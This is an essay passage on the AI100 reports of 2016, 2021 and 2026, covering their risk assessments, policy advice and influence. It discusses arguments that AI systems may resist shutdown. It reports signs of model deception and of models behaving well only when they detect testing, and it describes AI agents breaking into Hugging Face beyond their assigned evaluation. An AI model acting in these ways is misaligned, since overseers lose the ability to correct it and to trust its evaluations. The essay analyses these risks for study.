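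Katja Grace and colleagues asked about danger directly in another 2016 survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which collected answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent saw a 5% chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction. Only about a fifth of the people contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Even so, the result makes it hard to describe the panel's dismissal as the settled opinion of the field.

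Work by other safety researchers conflicts with the panel's reasoning about goals. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, because both help it reach that goal. In Russell's version, a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee can't do so if someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. On this view, an ordinary task with a badly chosen objective can be dangerous without any "self-sustaining long-term goals." The argument assumes that the system plans ahead and pursues its objective single-mindedly, which the specialized software of 2016 mostly didn't do.

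In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, addressed the claim about timing by pointing out that even people close to a breakthrough often can't tell that it is near. In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. If general AI would seem about as distant to experts shortly before it arrived as it does decades before, their sense that it is far off is only weak evidence that it is.

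### The 2021 panel and the dangers of ordinary use

Littman said in a news release quoted by GeekWire that AI had "made the leap from something that mostly happens in research labs" to something that affects people's lives. His panel therefore looked for danger in systems already in use. Stanford HAI's *New report assesses progress and risks of artificial intelligence* listed algorithmic discrimination and deliberate deception among the risks the panel wanted experts to reduce.

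AI100's 2021 report begins its discussion of AI's most pressing dangers with techno-solutionism, the belief that AI can cure social problems when it is only a tool. The panel warned that software for managing social services can become rigid and shut out migrants and others who don't fit its categories. It also described a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned because the tool had learned from past hiring records to disadvantage women. Employers may adopt such software to avoid human prejudice, but the software can learn that prejudice from their records and apply it to every applicant.

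The panel also worried that courts and the public would mistake a statistical estimate for a fact about a person. If a program accurately gives each of 100 defendants a 60% chance of committing another crime, about 40 of them will not, and a judge who assumes they all will is wrong about those 40. The panel doubted that adding a measure of confidence to each prediction would solve this, since nobody can guarantee that people will use it well. Defendants and job applicants may also be unable to challenge a decision if they can't find out how the software reached it. In one audit of a résumé-screening tool, the two strongest predictors of good job performance were the name Jared and having played high school lacrosse.

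The panel worried about disinformation from deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings made with AI, and from automated accounts that create a false impression of public agreement. It thought criminals, extremists and hostile states could use both to weaken trust in any shared account of the facts, and it called the result a threat to democracy.

The medical example shows how discrimination can arise without anyone intending it. A widely used program, sold by the company Optum, selected patients for extra care. Its designers left out race but had it predict each patient's future costs as a stand-in for how sick the patient was. American hospitals and doctors spent about $1,800 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same medical needs, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem in 2019 and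 calculated that correcting it would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This evidence is much stronger than anything available on existential risk in 2021, because researchers could compare the program's scores with patients' actual health.

The panel gave long-term risk two sentences near the start of its answer. In one, it wrote that "losing meaningful control" of AI systems became more worrying as they grew more capable and society relied on them more. In the other, it mentioned research on making systems less dependent on explicit objectives that are easy to get wrong. The panel then named spying and killing on a large scale as a particularly visible danger before turning to subtler ones. It dropped the first panel's reassurance but did not investigate the question it was meant to settle.

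The research in that second sentence includes Russell's own program. One of its basic results comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues. A robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for a person to decide. Let U be the value of the action to the person, which the robot doesn't know exactly. Acting at once yields E[U], the average over the possible values, and switching off yields 0. If the robot waits, a person who knows U will permit the action only when U is positive, so waiting yields E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once yields 2 on average, while waiting yields 6. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting, so it has no reason to keep its off switch working. The proof assumes the person always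 decides correctly, and it concerns an idealized robot far simpler than a language model.

Littman's panel also treated general AI differently, describing it as a goal that many researchers were pursuing. It defined general AI as having the flexibility of human intelligence and narrow AI as excelling at particular tasks, and it classed all the leading applications of 2021 as narrow. The panel discussed methods that might bring general AI closer, including self-supervised learning, in which a model trains on unlabeled data by predicting parts of it that are hidden from it. It thought a great deal remained to be done, especially on common sense.

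The Brown Daily Herald's *AI100 report hones in on latest social, ethical issues around artificial intelligence* (2021) highlighted the panel's view that people and machines have different forms of intelligence. If that is right, a machine could be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others for a long time, and there may be no single moment when AI reaches human level. This view offers little reassurance about danger, because a system that is very good at breaking into computers can do serious damage even if it has no common sense.

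### From speculation to active conflicts

Wooldridge's 2026 panel included among its main conclusions several dangers that earlier reports had given little attention. Military AI is the clearest case. It was outside the scope of the 2016 report, and the 2021 report discussed it mainly as a case study in the answer on government. According to Smith, the 2026 panel finds that military AI has gone from a "hypothetical point of speculation" to a transformative force in active conflicts. This exaggerates how new it is, because Israel was already exporting the Harpy, a drone that finds and attacks radar stations by itself, in the 1990s. The finding about current wars is still a large change for AI100.

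The panel concludes that AI has ended the century-old assumption that photographs and recordings are inherently trustworthy evidence. Forgers altered photographs long before AI, but convincing fakes used to require skill and time. Once everyone knows that recordings can easily be faked, a guilty person can also dismiss a genuine one, an advantage that the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the "liar's dividend." The 2021 panel had worried that fakes would damage trust, and the later panel treats that damage as already done.

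The panel names cybersecurity as a major area of risk because people can use AI to attack computer systems and because powerful AI systems might themselves cause real-world harm. Constantin reports that the panel found AI systems have discovered serious security flaws in code. Defenders can also use this ability to find and repair flaws before attackers find them. The concern about harm from AI systems themselves departs more clearly from the 2016 report, in which the first panel attributed the danger almost entirely to human misuse.

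The panel's broadest statement on danger is that "AI risks once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging." Smith doesn't name those risks in the list of takeaways. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, a separate assessment with contributions from 100 experts, provides some likely candidates. Its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, spoke in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026) of concerns that had been "only theoretical until this year." They included early signs of deception and cheating by models, and of situational awareness, a model's ability to recognize circumstances such as being tested. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every safety evaluation and still be dangerous. These signs make the old scenarios easier to study, but they don't establish how likely the worst outcomes are.

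Members of the panel have also warned that people can lose control of important decisions by delegating them to AI one at a time, even if each system does what its owner wants. In a *Financial Times* article on what they call "handoverism," summarized by Stanford HAI, they argue that deploying AI is a collective choice and is not technologically inevitable, and that society has to stay involved.

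General-purpose AI, which the study's leaders had regarded as science fiction in 2018, had by then arrived in at least one sense. Constantin quotes Wooldridge as saying that such tools have "gone from being a point of speculation to an everyday reality." Researchers disagree about whether these tools amount to AGI. Some care most about the range of tasks a model can do, while others want it to be as reliable as a skilled person, to keep learning on the job or to work for months without help. Without an agreed test, two researchers can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether AGI exists. Safety assessors can avoid this dispute by checking whether a system has a particular dangerous ability.

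### The Hugging Face break-in and the 2016 claim about goals

An incident in July 2026 tests the first panel's reasoning. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People had assigned the agents the evaluation, but Hugging Face was not part of it.

A break-in of this kind doesn't require the "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" that Stone's panel had in mind, so the panel's statement about machines and their goals may still be literally true. But it is less reassuring now, because agents can evidently do harm while doing work that people assigned them. The case fits Omohundro's and Russell's argument that a system can take harmful steps because they are useful for an ordinary task.

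The agents were being evaluated on cybersecurity, so they were already doing work close to hacking and might have behaved differently on another assignment. The break-in alone doesn't establish why they did it, so it can't confirm Omohundro's and Russell's explanation. The incident was a failure of control, but one break-in is very little evidence about the chance of human extinction.

### How the panel's tone compares with surveys of experts

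Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most capable AI models. That position is more drastic than anything in the 2026 panel's twelve takeaways, which describe emerging risks and fragmented governance without calling for a halt. Part of the difference comes from the method, since a survey can record a 55% to 45% split in opinion, while a panel has to find wording that all its members can sign. The survey also measured opinions about what should happen to AI development, and a person can favor slowing it because of fraud or concentrated power without expecting a catastrophe.

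MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* is a closer comparison because it covers the risks themselves. The researchers questioned 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which participants give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts judged that, on current trajectories, 18 of 24 areas of risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. Taken literally, those figures mean that the expected number of areas with a catastrophe is at least 1.8 (18 × 0.1), whether or not the risks are connected. Experts have no record of similar events on which to base these estimates, and people who study AI risk may be more worried than other researchers. But the estimates are specific enough to be wrong, whereas almost any outcome over the next five years would fit the panel's statement that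 science-fiction risks are "now emerging."

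## Policy advice, influence and the limits of a five-year report

Stone's panel, AI100's first, saw no imminent threat from AI, so it had little reason to ask for emergency measures. Most of its advice was about learning more. It recommended that every level of government acquire technical expertise in AI, that governments remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI systems, and that public and private funders spend more on such research.

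### What the 2016 panel wanted from regulators

The panel counted at least sixteen US agencies that governed parts of the economy related to AI. Officials in each would face new questions, such as who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes or an intelligent medical device fails. An agency without its own experts would have to get the answers from the companies it regulates.

The recommendation about obstacles to research reflected the panel's wish for academics and journalists to be able to test whether a company's software discriminates. Outsiders often have to do this by probing the software, for example by creating fake accounts and comparing the results. Two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids breaking digital locks, left it unclear whether such probing was legal.

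The panel expected pressure for tougher regulation and worried that poorly informed rules could stifle innovation or drive it to other countries. It preferred the approach it admired in privacy law, where the government sets broad duties, requires transparency and enforces both, but lets companies work out the details. Companies then hire privacy specialists, who form professional associations and spread good practice. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had argued similarly in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), and Mulligan sat on the Standing Committee that commissioned the report.

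Facebook's record shows a weakness in this approach. A company can have the staff and the procedures and still break the rules for years. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Facebook to run a privacy program that outside auditors would check, and in 2019 it fined the company $5 billion for violating the order. The case doesn't refute the panel's formula, which included "meaningful enforcement."

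### The 2021 answers on governments, companies and universities

By the time of the second report, more than 60 countries had started national AI initiatives, and companies and governments had produced many sets of ethical principles. AI100's *How should governments act to ensure AI is developed and used responsibly?* reports that at least 117 documents on AI principles appeared between 2015 and 2020, most of them from companies. Littman's panel thought the principles were of limited use unless governments could hold companies to them.

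The panel's main worry was that AI moves quickly and governments move slowly. It suggested several remedies:

- Regulators could study regulation itself, as the US Food and Drug Administration does, to learn which tests and rules work.
- Rules could concentrate on the riskiest uses and spare the rest. Developers could assess a system's likely effects before using it, as builders assess a project's effects on the environment.
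- Agencies could experiment before writing rules. The Federal Aviation Administration's test sites for drones send it data and incident reports that it uses in rulemaking.
- Private companies could do some of the regulating. In the version that Jack Clark and panel member Gillian Hadfield had proposed, AI companies would have to buy oversight from a private regulator licensed by the government.

The panel also wanted governments to spend more on AI research and to support AI education in schools. It took no position on banning lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many smaller countries had endorsed a ban, while the United States, Russia and the NATO countries generally argued that existing law was enough. The panel may have needed neutral wording to get the agreement of two of its members: Toby Walsh, a prominent campaigner for a ban,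 and Michael Horowitz, who later ran the Pentagon office responsible for policy on such weapons.

The panel was worried about an imbalance between universities and companies. AI100's *What should the roles of academia and industry be* puts American companies' spending on AI at more than $80 billion and the federal government's nondefense research spending at about $1.5 billion in 2020. The two figures may not cover the same period, but the gap is so large that this hardly matters. One study the panel cited found that a single language project trained nearly 4,800 models, which cost $103,000 to $350,000 in rented computing power. Few academics could afford that. Another study found that 131 AI professors left universities for industry between 2004 and 2018, and that 90 more cut back their academic work to work in industry.

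The panel pointed to shared models and public computing resources as ways to narrow the gap, and to internships and company-led courses as ways to train students. It also warned that a company can easily drop an ethics team whose findings threaten its business, a concern that a dispute at Google had recently made urgent. Researchers need data from companies to study AI's effects on society, but accepting it makes them more dependent on the companies they study. The panel thought government oversight might be necessary but didn't specify what kind. The imbalance has persisted. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced more than 90% of notable frontier models in 2025.

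AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) 2021 report released* (2021) outlines the answer on public sentiment in two parts, what drives people's understanding of AI and how to improve it. The panel thought the media often exaggerated both AI's potential and its dangers, but had also drawn attention to real problems such as bias. It urged researchers to talk with the public as well as educate it. Stone's panel had been more concerned that misunderstandings would turn people against useful technology.

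### The 2026 findings on governance and the public

Wooldridge's panel concluded that there had been very little such conversation. Smith listed among the panel's takeaways that AI is reshaping billions of lives, "yet the public has had little say in how it is developed and deployed."

Constantin reports that US voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures in early November, the week before the report came out. These votes let residents object to a data center's demands on local land, water and electricity, but they don't decide what companies train their models to do or how employers and schools use them. People may also be voting against data centers because they get no other vote on AI, so the results are a poor guide to what they think about AI as a whole.

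The panel also found that governance is fragmented, that governments increasingly treat AI as a matter of national security, and that states have little consensus on where it should go. A government that sees AI as a source of military advantage has a reason to hide its best systems from rivals, which makes joint testing or agreed limits harder to arrange. This is worse because a small number of American and Chinese organizations do most of the frontier development, so an agreement that left out either country would not apply to much of that work.

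These takeaways describe problems without assigning anyone a task. "Acquire technical expertise" is modest advice, but a reader can check whether a government has followed it.

### Evidence that anyone followed the advice

The *New York Times*, the *Christian Science Monitor*, NPR, the BBC and the CBC all covered the 2016 report. In 2018, the study's leaders said that they had received requests to translate the report into several languages, that teachers were using it in AI classes, and that governments and scientific organizations had asked members to give talks and organize workshops. In February 2017, Finland's prime minister, Juha Sipilä, invited Stone to speak when he announced a national AI strategy. The invitation shows that a government was interested, but not that Stone or the report changed the strategy.

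The leaders also wrote that the report had helped shape a series of White House workshops and the reports that followed. The workshops took place between May and July 2016, before AI100 published its report on September 1, so any influence on them must have come through drafts or the panel's members. The University of Washington, where panel member Ryan Calo taught law, hosted the first workshop. The White House published its own report on AI in October, so the finished AI100 report could have affected that.

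In the preface to its 2021 report, AI100 described the first report as "known to have influenced" discussions on government advisory boards and at workshops in several countries, but did not name the boards or any decision that changed. The citations are easier to verify. Gil and Selman's *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019) recommends the AI100 study as a review of the state of the art and says that it "builds on and extends this study." *Now, Later, and Lasting* (2024), a list of ten priorities for AI research and policy, cites AI100's first two reports.

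Most of these readers were already close to the study. Bart Selman had co-chaired the AAAI panel that led to AI100, and *Now, Later, and Lasting* is by Horvitz, Stone, McIlraith and Vincent Conitzer, all current or former members of the Standing Committee. Stone also included the 2021 report in the readings for a course he taught at the University of Texas in fall 2023. Some of the report's coverage came from its authors' own universities, including Brown's student newspaper and the institute that Hadfield directed in Toronto, though GeekWire covered it too.

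Later policies sometimes resemble the panels' advice, but that is weak evidence of influence. In 2020 a federal court found that researchers who broke websites' terms of service to test for discrimination would not be committing a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling partly removed an obstacle that Stone's panel had complained about, but the researchers had sued in June 2016, before the panel published anything. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts the strictest rules on the riskiest uses, an approach that Littman's panel discussed favorably, but the European Commission had proposed the law five months before the panel's report came out. There is no evidence that AI100 caused either change.

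Panel members may have had more influence than the reports. Littman went on to head the National Science Foundation division that funds much academic AI research, and Horowitz went to the Pentagon. They presumably brought what they had learned from colleagues on the panel to those jobs, but both were already experts, and nobody can separate the panel's effect from that of the rest of their careers.

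The 2026 report is less than a month old, so it is too early to look for its effects on policy. Its authors have been trying to reach people outside government with an article in the *Financial Times* and, according to Winter, a public discussion at the Deutsches Museum in Bonn on November 19.

### The AI Index

The AI Index may be AI100's most widely used product, although the study's panels don't write it. The study's leaders started it to publish information every year during the long gaps between panel reports. Yoav Shoham, a Stanford computer scientist and a member of the first Standing Committee, was its founding director, and the first edition appeared in late 2017.

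*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes the Index as, by March 2021, an independent initiative at Stanford HAI with two co-directors, Jack Clark and Raymond Perrault. It still shared people with AI100, its parent. That year, Erik Brynjolfsson, Barbara Grosz and James Manyika were on both the Index's steering committee and AI100's Standing Committee, and Terah Lyons was on both the steering committee and Littman's panel. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is the ninth edition. Its chair is Yolanda Gil (Ballon, *AI in 2026*, 2026), who was also one of the 2019 roadmap's two authors.

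The Index has a broad audience, according to its publisher. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) mentions citations in major newspapers and hundreds of academic papers, use by government agencies around the world, and briefings for companies such as IBM and Wells Fargo. Much of this reach is probably because a yearly number is easy to quote in a speech or a news story.

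The Index finds that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed, which anyone can check against test scores. Wooldridge's panel asked, about the same two countries, who will own the leading systems and who else will be able to use them, which test scores can't show. The Index involves judgment too, because somebody has to decide which models are "notable" and which tests matter, but its readers can see the figures and disagree with those choices. Littman's panel relied on the Index for its account of government policy, and the Standing Committee drew on the Index when writing that panel's charge.

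### Objections to the design

Insiders bring expertise, and a permanent series adds a form of accountability. Authors have a reason to be careful when they know a later panel will review their work, as Littman's panel did with the 2016 report.

The five-year interval is the most obvious problem. According to Constantin, the 2026 panel wrote, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it." The wait for the 2026 report did more harm. For almost four years after ChatGPT's release, AI100's latest report was one written before it. During those years the European Union passed its AI Act and governments began holding summits on AI safety. Officials who wanted AI100's advice on chatbots would have found a report that treated chatbots as a minor application.

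Defenders of the schedule can answer that a slow report should serve a different purpose from a fast one. It is hard to tell a lasting change from a fad in a yearly report, and the finding that the public has had little say won't be out of date in a month. The AI Index covers the years between, and members can publish on their own, as four of them did in 2024. This defense is fair for the historical part of the work but less convincing for the policy advice, which has to arrive before governments decide. A short update when something as large as ChatGPT appears between reports would take little work compared with convening a new panel.

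Using insiders also has drawbacks. Researchers with similar training can make the same mistake, as the first two panels did about scaling, and a process that seeks agreement may hide dissent. Littman's panel warned that research closely tied to industry might avoid questions that companies dislike. The same warning applies to AI100, whose panels and committee have included employees of technology companies.

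Academics have interests too, so a panel of researchers is not a neutral judge of whether the world needs more research. Two of the three recommendations in 2016 were for more research or fewer restrictions on it, and the 2021 panel asked governments to fund research and to consult researchers before changing the rules. The advice may still be right, and the spending figures support it.

AI100 has responded with a broader membership and the 2019 workshops. It also ran an Early Career Essay Competition for younger researchers to respond to the 2021 report. These steps bring in other views before and after the panel writes its report, but they don't change how the panel reaches its conclusions. Printing dissenting opinions or individual forecasts alongside the agreed text would do more to reveal a shared blind spot.

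The third difficulty is that the series changed its questions after the first report. Readers can compare the 2021 and 2026 reports question by question, but they have to piece together a comparison with 2016 from the annotations and scattered passages. The change was probably worth it, because a study of one continent's cities would have missed much of what followed, and it was better to change the questions after one report than after five. The next panel, whose report is due around 2031, could recover some of the lost comparison by grading the 2016 report's forecasts for 2030 one at a time.

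### Newer assessments by governments and the UN

AI100 had few rivals when it began, but governments have since set up their own assessments. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and the panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026.

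| | AI100 | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Follow AI and its effects on society over a century, and give advice | Summarize the evidence on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and on ways to manage the risks | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects outside the military |
| Authors | A panel of 12 to 17 that a committee of scholars recruits | More than 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio, with advisers whom governments nominate | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints |
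| Rhythm | About every five years | Yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly |
| Policy recommendations | Yes | No | No |

The two newer bodies have an advantage in reaching governments because governments asked for their work. They also publish often enough to inform a law while legislators are still writing it. AI100 has to find its own readers, and nobody is obliged to reply to its recommendations.

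AI100 can tell governments what to do, which the other two avoid, and it can examine military AI, which is outside the UN panel's mandate. Its endowment also protects it from changes of government or a loss of interest among states, whose support the other two depend on. AI100's next panel will be able to review forecasts made fifteen years earlier, while the other two are less than ten years old.
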